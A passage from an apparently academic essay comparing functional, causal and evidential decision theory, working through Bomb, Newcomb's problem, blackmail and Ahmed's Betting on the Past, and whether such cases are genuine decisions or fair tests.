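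Said Achmiz, a commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that the policy defence describes a different choice from the one the agent faces. If the agent had to choose first and open the boxes afterwards, Left would be an excellent gamble. But the boxes are already open, so an agent who takes Left is choosing certain death to save $100, rather than a tiny risk of death.

This objection weakens the comparison with the plane crash, because those passengers boarded before anyone knew that the plane would crash. The agent in Bomb is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that the plane will crash and boards anyway. A defender of FDT can reply that, for the analogy to match Bomb, nearly every plane must be doomed for people who would turn back at the gate and safe for people who would board regardless. Achmiz could accept this and still ask why it should matter to someone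 at the gate of a doomed plane.

Abram Demski, who works on decision theories of this family, replies in the comments on MacAskill's essay that performance should be measured from the prior, the probabilities that define the problem before the agent has seen anything. He compares the complaint about Bomb to that of a gambler who takes a bet with trillion-trillion-to-one odds in their favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. By this standard, CDT and EDT are the theories that fail in Bomb, because their followers can expect to pay $100.

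MacAskill thinks judging from the prior gives absurd results in ordinary life. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He argues that avocado is the better choice from the prior, yet you should obviously take the hummus. Demski replies that this confuses acts with policies. A policy can specify different choices for different discoveries, and "eat whichever I turn out to prefer" is better from the prior than "eat avocado no matter what". In most problems, the best policy is to do whatever seems best once the evidence is in. Bomb is an exception because the predictor's behaviour depends on what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

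Demski's standard also changes what counts as a decision problem. He thinks every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the construction. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor, her error rate, and all the occasions when she leaves the box empty. If someone says only that Left is fatal and Right costs $100, an agent who follows FDT will take Right. Adding the predictor makes this a different problem for that agent, but it changes nothing for followers of CDT and EDT, because they already know where the bomb is.

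The same disagreement affects Guaranteed Payoffs, which Demski and several other commenters reject. One of their examples is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take them to town only if he predicts that they will pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker knows they are safe whether or not they pay, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires them to keep the money. A driver who predicts accurately will therefore not rescue people who accept the principle.

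Vaniver gives a less dramatic example. A predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin in which you win $2 or lose $1, but the loser may back out. The predictor pays only if it expects you would have paid had you lost. Someone who always pays gains an average of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 per bet. Someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs backs out after losing, so the predictor doesn't pay when they win, and they gain nothing.

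These cases show that accepting Guaranteed Payoffs can leave an agent worse off, which MacAskill needn't deny. They show that the principle is false only if we have already agreed to judge acts by what they would have been worth before the evidence came in. Bomb, in turn, is decisive against FDT only for readers who already think the agent should judge its options by what it now knows.

### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

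MacAskill traces the disagreement to a distinction from moral philosophy. A criterion of rightness determines which acts are right, while a decision procedure is a method that an agent follows or is built to follow. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly, and would do better to follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may think that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but that people do more good by keeping their promises without calculating.

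He argues that CDT and EDT assess acts directly. When Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents get more utility, they mostly seem to be asking which procedure would serve an agent best over its lifetime. They then judge each act by whether it conforms to that procedure. He finds it odd to compare FDT with CDT and EDT as if all three answered the same question.

He also doubts that FDT is the best procedure. He argues that the best procedure depends on the world the agent lives in, since nobody would want their child to adopt FDT in a society that burned FDT's followers at the stake. He adds that no human brain could perform the calculations these theories require, so the best procedure for a person would be a collection of rough rules. Heighn replies that agents can use approximations. He agrees that the purpose of FDT is to produce the most utility over an agent's lifetime, and thinks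 it irrelevant that CDT and EDT may have had a different purpose. He dismisses the example of the burnings because someone could invent a similar punishment for followers of any theory. MacAskill objects that nobody has defined the fair problems in which FDT is supposed to excel.

MacAskill's own proposal, which he calls global CDT, keeps both standards. It assesses everything by its expected causal effects, including acts, rules and character traits. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A global causal decision theorist can say that betrayal is the rational act but that a cooperative character is the rational one to have if other people can tell who is cooperative. This may be the best character even though someone who has it will sometimes act irrationally.

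Demski thinks this separation is unstable. An agent who follows CDT or EDT would often pick FDT if given the chance to choose a procedure for later problems, while an agent who follows FDT would stick with it. In his view, the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts. But one can consistently think that a trait is worth having and that some of the acts it produces are mistakes. A mild phobia of heights might save a climber's life on most mountains but lead them to make the mistake of not crossing a safe bridge on one of them.

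### Testing acts and testing theories

In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), Preston Greene describes the same split by comparing a decision theorist to a pharmacologist, who varies the treatment, holds everything else constant, and observes how many patients recover. The treatment is the independent variable. To compare decisions this way, we have to decide whether the independent variable is the act or the theory the agent uses to choose its acts.

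Greene illustrates this with the philosopher James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem. On Friday, a psychologist puts $1 million into your bank account only if he predicts that you will refuse the $1,000 he will offer you on Monday. If we vary the act, we hold the bank balance fixed, and accepting leaves you with $1,000 more. If we vary the theory, we start the experiment before Friday, so the psychologist can respond to the change, and people whose theory recommends refusing do better. Greene concludes that causal reasoning supports either answer, depending on whether we are testing the act or the theory.

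The experiment on theories does not favor a theory merely because it correlates with success. In the smoking lesion, a case like Fisher's, smoking and cancer have a common cause that neither an agent's act nor its theory can bring about. Whether we vary the act or the theory, people who refrain lose the pleasure of smoking and get cancer just as often.

Greene still has to account for agents who are mistaken about their situation, since we want to test their decisions and not their information. He takes everything the agent believes about the problem, imagines a situation in which those beliefs are true, and works out the average results there. A flu treatment isn't a failure just because it does nothing for people who wrongly think they have flu, and he applies the same reasoning to decision theories.

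We can run both experiments on Bomb. To test acts, we take many people who see a bomb in Left and assign half of them to each box. Everyone assigned to Left dies, and everyone assigned to Right loses $100. To test theories, we assign people to follow FDT or CDT before the predictor runs her simulation. Among a trillion trillion FDT followers, we should expect one to die and the rest to keep their $100. In a CDT group of the same size, we should expect all but about one to lose $100.

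Greene prefers to test theories when asking what makes a decision rational. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all prevent people from getting what they want, and he finds it odd to count their rationality as another obstacle. But he grants that someone who thinks rationality is about acts can consistently accept that rational people sometimes end up worse off. We can learn from the experiments what happens under each choice of variable, but not which variable to choose.

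Greene's approach also limits which cases can test a theory. If the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born, the agent's choice of theory couldn't have influenced it, and the experiment would test whatever produced the agent. MacAskill says only that the predictor in Bomb is long dead. If she died before the agent existed, Bomb doesn't test decision theories by Greene's standard. FDT still recommends Left, because it doesn't require the influence on the predictor to be causal.

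Greene judges theories by how often they outperform their rivals, and suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate test. One bad result therefore need not rule out a theory, just as a drug can be worth prescribing even if it harms one patient. But a single counterexample could still refute his account of rationality, on which the rational act in any problem is the one recommended by a theory whose followers do best in that problem. Bomb may be such a counterexample if the predictor ran her simulation after the agent adopted a theory, because the theory whose followers do best in that version recommends Left.

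### Schwarz's objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz reaches the same verdict as MacAskill using less exotic cases. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. In one of his cases, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz calls this insane because you have already received the threat and can't now choose not to have received it.

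FDT's recommendation depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts who would pay, as one of Schwarz's commenters points out. Suppose exposure would cost you $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay. A policy of paying then costs $1. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of $100,000 times the chance that the blackmailer threatens you anyway, so it is cheaper only if that chance is below 1 in 100,000. With a less accurate blackmailer, FDT also recommends paying. Schwarz accepts this but replies that the blackmailer could be accurate enough, and that possibility is sufficient for a counterexample.

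Schwarz also questions the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who have received a threat, those who follow CDT do far better. If we also count the threats that people avoid, FDT followers may do better overall, but so might people with other useful traits. A CDT follower who is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay, so a good predictor will leave them alone. To succeed in a world like ours, Schwarz would design an agent that follows CDT and cares about other people.

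In Schwarz's Procreation case, you are deciding whether to have children. You know that it would make you miserable, but you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist unhappily than not at all. So FDT recommends having them, and its followers are more miserable than followers of CDT. Some commenters reply that the case is unfair or incoherent. They argue that the father could have had the same reason only if his own father had faced the same choice, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answers that you need only have reason to believe that your father was in your position, even if he was not. This makes the case coherent but leaves FDT's recommendation uncertain, because nobody has worked out in detail what would follow if FDT had recommended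 something else.

Another commenter compares thought experiments to unit tests, which programmers use to check each part of a program. The commenter argues that if each case were turned into code that takes a strategy and returns a score, a correct theory should get the top score every time, however contrived the case. This is the counterexample method used in defence of FDT, which the commenter believes passes every such test. Schwarz replies that somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his own standard FDT fails every test in his essay. He would judge a theory by how well agents who follow it choose across a wide range of problems, however they came to face them. He admits that he can't prove his standard is better, and says neither side can prove its judgement of the blackmail case from neutral premises.

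### The verdict as a commitment

One way around this impasse is to treat FDT as a theory of what to commit to. Nearly everyone agrees that if you could bind yourself in advance to refuse blackmail, and the blackmailer would know, you should. You could go further and commit, once and for all, to acting in every future case as you would have wanted to bind yourself to act. Taking Left in Bomb would then be keeping a commitment, and nobody would have to claim that the act itself is rational. The proposal therefore doesn't conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs, which concerns what an agent should choose in the situation it is in.

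But nothing in Bomb suggests the agent ever made such a commitment. In a discussion under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, one commenter argues that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes. Another points out that the person can accept this and still say they should take Right, since they made no commitment. The first commenter agrees.

Greene finds the same difficulty in earlier theories of this kind. Edward McClennen held that rational agents carry out plans they have resolved to follow. That helps only if they know about the prediction in time to make a resolution, which people in Newcomb's problem usually don't. Christopher Meacham proposed instead that agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do, whether or not they ever considered it. His proposal covers the people McClennen's theory leaves out, but it is no longer an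 account of keeping commitments, since most of these people never made any. If someone finds taking Left absurd, learning that they would once have promised to take it will not make it seem less absurd.

A general commitment covers more cases than a specific resolution, because the agent needn't foresee each problem. But it can influence only predictors who examine the agent after the agent has made it. The agent must also keep the commitment after seeing the bomb. Whether a human could do that is a psychological question that MacAskill's stipulations don't settle.

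### Whether the standard for one task can refute a theory of the other

The chess example suggests that a theory should be judged only by what it is meant to do. The advice against bringing the queen out early is only meant to help people win more often, so a position in which doing so is the best move doesn't refute it. Similarly, the definition of checkmate can be correct even though it is useless for choosing an opening. If FDT is only a proposal about how to build agents, the death in Bomb is a loss its designers have already accounted for, at an expected 10⁻²⁴ lives per encounter. And if CDT is only a criterion for judging acts, it doesn't matter that its followers end up with less money in Newcomb's problem.

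But a defender who accepts this answer can no longer use Newcomb's problem against CDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares still want to do. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, they call FDT "a more useful and general theory of rational choice". *Cheating Death in Damascus* also uses individual cases to argue that CDT and EDT are mistaken. Anyone who argues this way can't dismiss Bomb as only one case and has to say, as Heighn and Demski do, that Left is the right choice.

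Results in one task would bear on the other if a principle connected them. According to Greene, the philosopher David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. With this principle, FDT's success as a design would show that its recommendations are rational, and Bomb would count against both the principle and the theory. The principle is attractive in Parfit's hitchhiker, where it seems reasonable to pay the driver who saved you, but it seems very implausible in Bomb.

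Many people would pay the driver and also refuse to take Left. Gauthier's later view fits both reactions. On this view, it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never committed to it. The hitchhiker who pays is alive and $1,000 poorer, which is better than being dead in the desert. The agent who takes Left dies, but would have lost only $100 without the commitment. But the revised view also requires giving in to the $1 blackmailer, because refusing once the threat has arrived leaves you ruined, whereas without the commitment to refuse you would have paid a dollar.

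## The view that some scenarios are not decisions the theory can address

MacAskill and Schwarz take it for granted that the people in their cases have a choice to make. Other philosophers deny this about Newcomb's problem and its relatives. Someone deciding whether to study for an exam regards the question as open and expects studying to affect the result. If a story takes away either belief, they argue, the person in it has nothing to decide. The argument has three steps:

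1. Decision theories rank the options of agents who can regard their choice as open and as a cause of what follows.
2. In some scenarios, the agent can't regard its choice in this way.
3. In those scenarios a decision theory gives no verdict, so critics have no verdict to fault.

A philosopher can accept that some scenarios are not decisions and still hold that a correct decision theory is right about every decision problem. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem holds for every right-angled triangle, and nobody could refute it by measuring a circle. But it is harder to tell whether Newcomb's problem is a decision problem than to tell a circle from a triangle, because the agent seems able to take either one box or both.

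### Jeffrey's argument

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) ranks options by the formula now identified with EDT. Jeffrey later accepted Newcomb's problem as a decision problem and thought that taking both boxes was correct. At the end of his last book, *Subjective Probability: The Real Thing* (2004), he renounced much of what he had said about the problem, as Fitelson noted in a review of the book, *Subjective Probability* (2005). He now held that Newcomb problems are not decision problems. He gives his reasoning in detail in *Chapter 4: Decision*, a text posted online.

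Jeffrey begins by contrasting a spectator, whose probabilities change through observation, with a deliberating agent, who expects her probabilities to change because she is becoming more or less likely to take some option. The student from the exam case has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. As she becomes more likely to study, her overall chance of passing rises, but those two conditional probabilities stay the same. Jeffrey calls this constancy rigidity, and thinks it shows that she regards studying as a cause of passing. The probability that she studied, given that she passed, is not rigid. If she is 50% likely to study, the news that she passed would make it 82% likely that she had studied. If she is 90% likely to study, the same news would make it 98% likely.

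Newcomb problems, in his view, give the agent too much information. Suppose you know that the predictor is right about 90% of people who take both boxes and 90% of people who take one. Suppose you also know that, of the people whose closed box is empty, 99% took both. The odds that you will take both boxes are then:

(0.99 × 0.1) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9) = 11 to 1

Before you have deliberated, the three figures together give a probability of 11/12 that you will take both boxes. In an ordinary decision problem you would know only the first two, and the third would change as you made up your mind.

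The usual story leaves out the third figure, so this argument doesn't apply to it. But Jeffrey has another argument, which models how the predictor might succeed by treating your choice and the prediction as two draws from an urn of tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. If you initially treat every proportion as equally likely, the closed box has a 2/3 chance of being full if you take one box and a 1/3 chance if you take both. The expected payoff is then about $667,000 for taking one box and $334,000 for taking both, so EDT favours one box.

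As you lean towards taking both boxes, however, you should come to think that the urn holds mostly 2s. Suppose your opinion has moved as far as it would if you had seen t draws, all of them 2s. The probability that the closed box is empty is now (t + 2)/(t + 3) if you take both boxes and (t + 1)/(t + 3) if you take one. The difference is 1/(t + 3), and EDT favours one box only while $1,000,000 times that difference exceeds $1,000. The two options are equal at t = 997, and beyond that even EDT favours both boxes. The same happens if you lean towards one box and come to think that the urn holds mostly 1s. The probabilities that favoured one box at the start therefore change during the deliberation that was meant to use them. Jeffrey concludes that you are finding out what is in the urn rather than deciding anything.

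Jeffrey thinks the point is easier to see in Fisher's story about the gene. Suppose a smoker has a 30% chance of carrying the bad version. Carriers continue smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2, compared with 0.5 and 0.01 for everyone else. Someone who continues then has a 9.3% chance of cancer, and someone who quits has a 2.5% chance, although smoking does no harm in the story. With Jeffrey's utilities, the expected utility of quitting is 1.8 units higher than that of continuing. But if the smoker learned which version they had, continuing would be better, by 4.2 units with the bad version and 4.96 with the good one. He describes a smoker who believes Fisher's story as someone trying to discover how their mind "is already made up". The gene has already set the odds of continuing at either 9 to 1 or 1 to 1, and the smoker can't choose between those odds.

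Jeffrey compares Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that keeps climbing until it arrives back where it began. Nobody could build such a staircase, even though each step makes sense.

Yet he also thinks that Fisher's smoker would be foolish to quit. So even where there is no decision, one preference between the outcomes is still right, and CDT is the theory that matches it. That weakens the third step of the argument for exclusion. If people in these stories can have sensible or foolish preferences, critics can ask which decision theory ranks the outcomes sensibly, whether or not anyone can choose between them.

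### Slezak's version

Slezak thinks Newcomb's problem has no right answer, even in principle. He criticises philosophers who look for a hidden common cause of the choice and the prediction, such as a gene or a brain state. If the predictor scans a brain state from before the decision, the agent might still change its mind. If the predictor scans the state that is the decision, the prediction depends on something that hasn't happened yet. Slezak concludes that we should leave the link between choice and prediction unexplained, as we do with time travel in fiction, and look at the logic of the story.

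On his reconstruction, the agent is trying to do the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts, and the predictor forecasts whatever the agent does. The agent is therefore trying to choose the opposite of whatever it chooses. This has the same form as the Liar paradox, which arises from the sentence "This sentence is false."

The contradiction depends on the agent wanting to do the opposite of the forecast, and Newcomb's problem doesn't require that. Someone who takes both boxes would like the predictor to have expected one box, but if it expected both, they still collect $1,000 without any paradox. Slezak's predictor is also wrong 5% of the time, so the agent can do the opposite of the forecast without contradiction.

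Slezak describes how to run the problem in a laboratory. Electrical activity in the brain begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding to move, and a computer could detect it and fill or empty the box in that time. He takes this to show that it is futile to include a prediction of your own behaviour in your deliberations. But the volunteers would leave with real money, some with more than others, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem is incoherent.

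### Joyce's reply to Jeffrey

In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that Jeffrey is mistaken about the evidence agents have about their own acts. As Joyce reads him, Jeffrey thinks people in Newcomb problems know so much about the correlation between their acts and the state of the world that they can't regard their choices as causes, and so can't regard themselves as free. Joyce replies that agents' beliefs about what they are about to do are very closely tied to the immediate causes of their acts. By making up their minds, agents create new evidence, which can outweigh any correlation they knew about beforehand.

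Joyce's whole reply rests on that step. If the agent who worked out an 11/12 probability of taking both boxes now resolves to take only the closed one, that resolution is far better evidence of what it will do than the three figures were. Such a resolution can make either choice nearly certain. A diner who knows that eleven in twelve people with their tastes order coffee can still decide on tea and expect to order it. Joyce says that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. He concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and that they are counterexamples to EDT.

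This answers the complaint about too much information. It doesn't show that the probability of an empty box, given each act, stays constant as the agent deliberates, but a causal decision theorist doesn't need this, because CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever those probabilities are.

Joyce's step does not extend to logical connections, because new evidence can't outweigh them the way it can outweigh even a very strong statistical correlation. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, used a case built around a logical connection to argue against CDT.

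### Betting on the Past

You must take one of two bets on a proposition P. P says that the state of the world in the past, together with the laws of nature, was such as to cause you to take Bet 2. You are certain that determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws fix everything that happens. You are also certain that you can't affect either of them. The payoffs are:

| | P is true | P is false |
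|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Take Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

Bet 1 leaves you $9 better off than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, and your choice can't cause P to be either, so Bet 1 is dominant in the sense that matters to CDT. If x is the probability of P, Bet 1 is worth 10x − (1 − x) = 11x − 1 and Bet 2 is worth x − 10(1 − x) = 11x − 10, so CDT recommends Bet 1 whatever x is.

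But if you take Bet 1, the past didn't cause you to take Bet 2, so P is false and you lose $1. If you take Bet 2, the past did cause you to take it, so P is true and you win $1. Nobody wins or loses $10. EDT recommends Bet 2, and Kment agrees in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, where he compares taking Bet 1 to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

Ahmed's original agent is highly confident of determinism but not certain of it. If determinism is false, the past didn't determine the agent's choice, so P is false whichever bet the agent takes. Bet 1 therefore loses $1 whether or not determinism is true. Bet 2 wins $1 if determinism is true and loses $10 if it isn't. If the agent's confidence in determinism is the same whichever bet they take, Bet 2 has the higher expected payoff once that confidence exceeds 9/11, or about 82%.

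Causal decision theorists say that successful one-boxers did better only because they had better options to begin with, and they can try a similar answer in Ahmed's case. Someone who takes Bet 1 loses $1, but P was false, so with the same past Bet 2 would have lost them $10. In Newcomb's problem, the worse alternative could have happened, since a person with an empty closed box could have taken only that box and left with nothing. In Ahmed's case, taking Bet 2 after the same past would break the laws of nature.

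In 2018 Joyce used the term "pseudo-Newcomb problems" for cases that resemble Newcomb's problem but are not genuine instances of it. The term suggests a way to exclude Ahmed's case. An agent who is certain that the past has already fixed its bet might be unable to regard the bet as open, and then it would face no decision for CDT to get wrong. But many people believe in determinism and still have to make choices, such as whether to study for an exam. If the belief alone removed the choice, no decision theory would apply to anything a determinist did. A causal theorist who wants to exclude Ahmed's case therefore needs a reason that does not also exclude ordinary decisions like studying for an exam.

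### What to hold fixed

If CDT goes wrong here, it is because of what the theory holds fixed when an agent supposes that it acts differently. David Lewis's influential account of such suppositions keeps the past as it was until shortly before the act, then allows a small violation of the laws of nature. This violation usually makes no difference to the payoffs, but it does when the bet is about the laws themselves.

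Suppose you care only about speaking the truth and are confident of some deterministic theory, and someone asks you whether it is true. If it is true and you are in fact going to answer "yes", then had you answered "no", a small violation of the theory would have made it false and your answer correct. If it is true and you are in fact going to answer "no", then had you answered "yes", a violation would have made that answer wrong. If the theory is false, "no" is correct. Kment proves in general that, on this version of CDT, "no" is never worse than "yes", however strong your evidence for the theory.

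Adam Elga (2022) showed in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that changing the account of supposition won't solve the problem. He considers every theory that he calls suppositional, meaning one that ranks options by their expected utility on the supposition that the agent takes them. CDT and EDT both do this, but they read "if" differently.

*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) sets out the proof using two problems in which you either raise your hand or keep it down. Let D be a deterministic theory of which you are confident, and let H be the proposition that the past was of a kind that, given D, leads to your raising your hand. In the first problem, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. In the second, you receive $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever you do, and an extra $1,000 if you keep your hand down.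 This is Newcomb's problem with the past in place of the predictor. A causal theorist says you should raise your hand in the first problem and keep it down in the second.

The letters below are the probabilities of each combination on each supposition:

| | D and H | D but not H | H but not D | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose you raise it | a | 0 | b | c |
| Suppose you keep it down | 0 | e | d | f |

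The zeros are there because D and H together guarantee that your hand goes up, and D without H guarantees that it doesn't. Raising your hand is better in the first problem only if D is more probable on the top row than its falsehood is on the bottom row:

a > d + f

In the second problem, raising your hand is worth $1,000,000 × (a + b), and keeping it down is worth $1,000,000 × d + $1,000. Keeping it down is better only if:

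a + b − d < 0.001

Causal theorists think you should keep your hand down however small the bonus is compared with the million, so the right-hand side can be as close to zero as we like. Therefore a + b is no greater than d, and so a is no greater than d. But the first problem requires a to be greater than d, so no suppositional theory can give both answers. Elga concludes that causal theorists must either give up one of the answers or abandon suppositional theories.

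Fusco defends CDT by questioning the proof's assumption that the agent brings the same starting probabilities to both problems. She treats the laws of nature as a predictor, like a former roommate who knows you well enough to forecast what you will do. An agent that notices it is leaning towards raising its hand gets evidence for H, and one leaning the other way gets evidence against it. CDT's formula uses the agent's current probabilities, so its recommendation can shift as the agent deliberates, an effect known as decision dependence that Brian Skyrms and others have studied. If the two problems push the agent's probabilities in different directions, a and d needn't stand for the same numbers in both inequalities, and the contradiction doesn't follow.

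Fusco's reply would let a causal theorist keep both answers without declaring either problem out of scope. But it implies that whether CDT favours an option can depend on how confident the agent already is that it will take that option. This will trouble anyone who thinks a decision theory should determine the choice from the agent's initial information.

Other philosophers propose holding the laws fixed and supposing that the whole past was slightly different. That version of CDT recommends Bet 2 in Ahmed's case, because P would be true if you took Bet 2 and false if you took Bet 1. Kment answers with a new bet, at the same odds, on whether the laws and the exact state the universe was actually in at noon yesterday together require you to take Bet 2. Because the bet specifies that state, supposing a different past makes no difference to it. Bet 1 is again better by $9 in both columns, and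 everyone who takes it again loses $1.

### Foreknowledge and the illusion of control

A causal theorist might instead keep the awkward cases within the theory's scope and explain away our reactions to them. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow takes this approach to agents who have news from the future, arguing that they pose no new problem for CDT.

In one of Gallow's cases, two boxes always have the same contents. Both hold $100 if a predictor expected you to take the left one and $10 if she expected you to take the right one, and you are certain that she was correct. EDT favours the left box, because taking it would be evidence that you are getting $100. CDT is indifferent. Gallow thinks that CDT is right and that the pull towards the left box is an illusion, because you control what you will have reason to believe about the boxes but not what is in them. He asks us to imagine watching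 a friend who follows EDT and would pay up to $90 for the left box. If we could see $100 in both boxes, we would think the friend was wasting money.

Gallow treats an oracle in the same way. Santa has left two gifts, one for you and one for your sister. One holds a toy and the other a lump of coal. You can put a decorative sticker on either gift. An oracle who sees the future tells you that the gift with the sticker will hold the toy. Gallow argues that putting the sticker on your own gift, though tempting, would not change what is inside, because Santa has already packed both gifts. If you had put the sticker on the other gift, the contents would have been the same and the oracle would have reported something else.

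His advice is to look at a choice as someone better informed would. That works well for the boxes, but it is hard to apply to Ahmed's bet. A friend who knew that P was true would also know that you were going to take Bet 2, since that is what P means. The friend could still say that Bet 1 would pay more with P true, but they would be recommending a bet they knew you wouldn't take, and nobody can win that larger payoff because P rules out taking Bet 1.

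### Kment's combined theory

Kment builds the distinction into his theory. He thinks an agent should evaluate each option assuming that the option is compatible with all the facts the decision doesn't affect. If those facts already fix what the agent will do, the agent should use EDT. If they don't, it should use CDT. An agent that is unsure should evaluate its options both ways and take a weighted average, with weights that depend on how likely it thinks each case is.

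The theory recommends Bet 2 to a convinced determinist facing Ahmed's bets. It recommends taking both of Newcomb's boxes to someone who is certain that nothing outside their control fixes their choice. Kment takes no position on whether people who believe the past fixes their acts can regard themselves as free. They face a decision either way, and the only question is which rule they should use.

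He acknowledges that his theory disagrees with CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem, and that he must reject the usual dominance principle. The disagreement could be extensive. Let w be the weight on the EDT evaluation, and suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not outside facts fix the choice. EDT then favours one box by $979,000, and CDT favours two by $1,000. One box has the higher average when:

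979,000w > 1,000(1 − w)

That is true whenever w is above 1 in 980. If the weight is the agent's confidence that outside facts fix its choice, almost anyone who takes determinism seriously should take one box. Many causal theorists would not accept that result just to get Ahmed's bet right. But the theory has an advantage over plain exclusion, since it gives the determinist an answer.

### The predictor as a player

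Another argument for exclusion is that some scenarios include a predictor, which acts on its expectation of what you will do, as an opponent in a game would. In a one-person decision, the other facts don't respond to the agent's plans. Rain falls whether or not anyone expects you to carry an umbrella. On this argument, cases with a predictor therefore belong to game theory, where a good strategy can lose in some situations. A negotiator known for refusing insulting offers receives better ones, although each refusal loses money. On this view, a person who refuses a blackmailer and is ruined has followed a good strategy in a situation where it loses.

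Slezak compares Newcomb's problem to the prisoner's dilemma. Their payoff tables have the same structure, with the prediction in place of the other prisoner's move. But the prediction only reflects the agent's own choice, so in Slezak's view the agent is playing against itself and mistakes the predictor for another player.

Some predictor cases look more natural as games. In Ahmed's *Dicing with Death*, you meet Death in Damascus. Tomorrow he will be either there or in Aleppo, and you will die if you are in the same city as him. He chose the city long ago by predicting where you would go. For a small fee, a merchant offers to toss a coin to decide where you go, and Death can't predict how it will land.

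Let x be the probability that Death will be in Aleppo, and let your life be worth 10 units. Staying in Damascus is worth 10x and going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − x). These add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more. Paying to let the coin decide is worth 5 minus the fee. CDT therefore never recommends paying for the coin, even though people who choose for themselves nearly always die and half of those who pay for the coin survive. Random choice is a standard defence against an opponent who is good at guessing your moves.

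In the undergraduate dissertation *On Dicing with Death*, Lu makes the more modest complaint that the case is incoherent, or at least incomplete, until someone explains how Death can predict everything about you but not how a coin lands. Lu argues that once this is explained, it is no longer clear that paying for the coin is sensible. This complaint would require critics to say how a predictor works before they use one, but it wouldn't put predictors out of scope.

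Calling the predictor a player doesn't remove the need for a decision theory, because each player in a game still has to choose, given what it expects the others to do. If the agent in Newcomb's problem moved first and the predictor filled the box afterwards, a follower of CDT would also take one box. But the agent moves last. Game theorists usually solve such games by working backwards from the last move, and at that point taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Someone who thinks the agent should follow the strategy it would have wanted to commit to will reject that method, so the dispute between judging acts and judging policies continues within game theory. The argument also doesn't exclude Betting on the Past, because that scenario has no other player responding to the agent.

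### Excluding Ahmed's case but keeping Newcomb's

Causal theorists who want to use Newcomb's problem against EDT need a criterion that excludes Ahmed's case from the theory's scope but not Newcomb's. Excluding cases where the agent believes in determinism would also exclude the exam. It would exclude Newcomb's problem too, for any agent who thinks the predictor succeeds by working out what the past makes people do.

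A better boundary would exclude decision tables with impossible entries, such as Ahmed's. To win $10 on Bet 1, you would have to take it while P was true, but P is true only if you take Bet 2. Nobody can do that, whether or not determinism is true. With a 99% accurate predictor, an agent can take both boxes and win $1,001,000, though few will. A causal theorist could say that dominance reasoning compares outcomes column by column, and so requires every entry to be possible. This gives the restriction a justification beyond excusing a single failure. It excludes only the versions of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor can't be wrong. EDT favours one box at any accuracy above 50.05%, so causal theorists can still use many other versions against it.

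Ahmed's question still arises after the impossible entries are removed. For a determinist, the only possible result of Bet 1 is then losing $1, and the only possible result of Bet 2 is winning $1. It is hard to believe that a theory of rational choice has nothing to recommend to someone who knows this.

Supporters of EDT can also draw a boundary that suits them. By Jeffrey's test, a story contains a decision if the probabilities of the states, given each act, are rigid, meaning that they stay constant as the agent deliberates. These probabilities change in Jeffrey's urn model of Newcomb's problem but stay constant in Ahmed's case, because for a determinist the probability of P is always 1 given Bet 2 and 0 given Bet 1. The test therefore excludes Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists use against EDT, and keeps Ahmed's case, which EDT handles well. A causal theorist can fairly answer that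 the test fails in Ahmed's case, because Jeffrey meant rigidity to show that the agent regards its act as a cause, and this agent is certain that its bet has no effect on the past.

Even the better boundary does little to protect CDT. If Ahmed's payoffs stay the same but P is the proposition that a 99% accurate predictor expected you to take Bet 2, every entry in the table is possible and the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. CDT still recommends Bet 1. Those who take it lose an average of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = $0.89, and those who take Bet 2 gain the same amount. The causal theorist must reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the losers mostly faced worse options and chose the better of them. If that reply is sound, CDT could be defended in a case almost identical to Ahmed's without ruling any case out of scope. If it isn't, CDT fails on a problem that its defenders have placed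 within its scope, and they can no longer fault EDT for taking one box.

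## The view that only fair problems count

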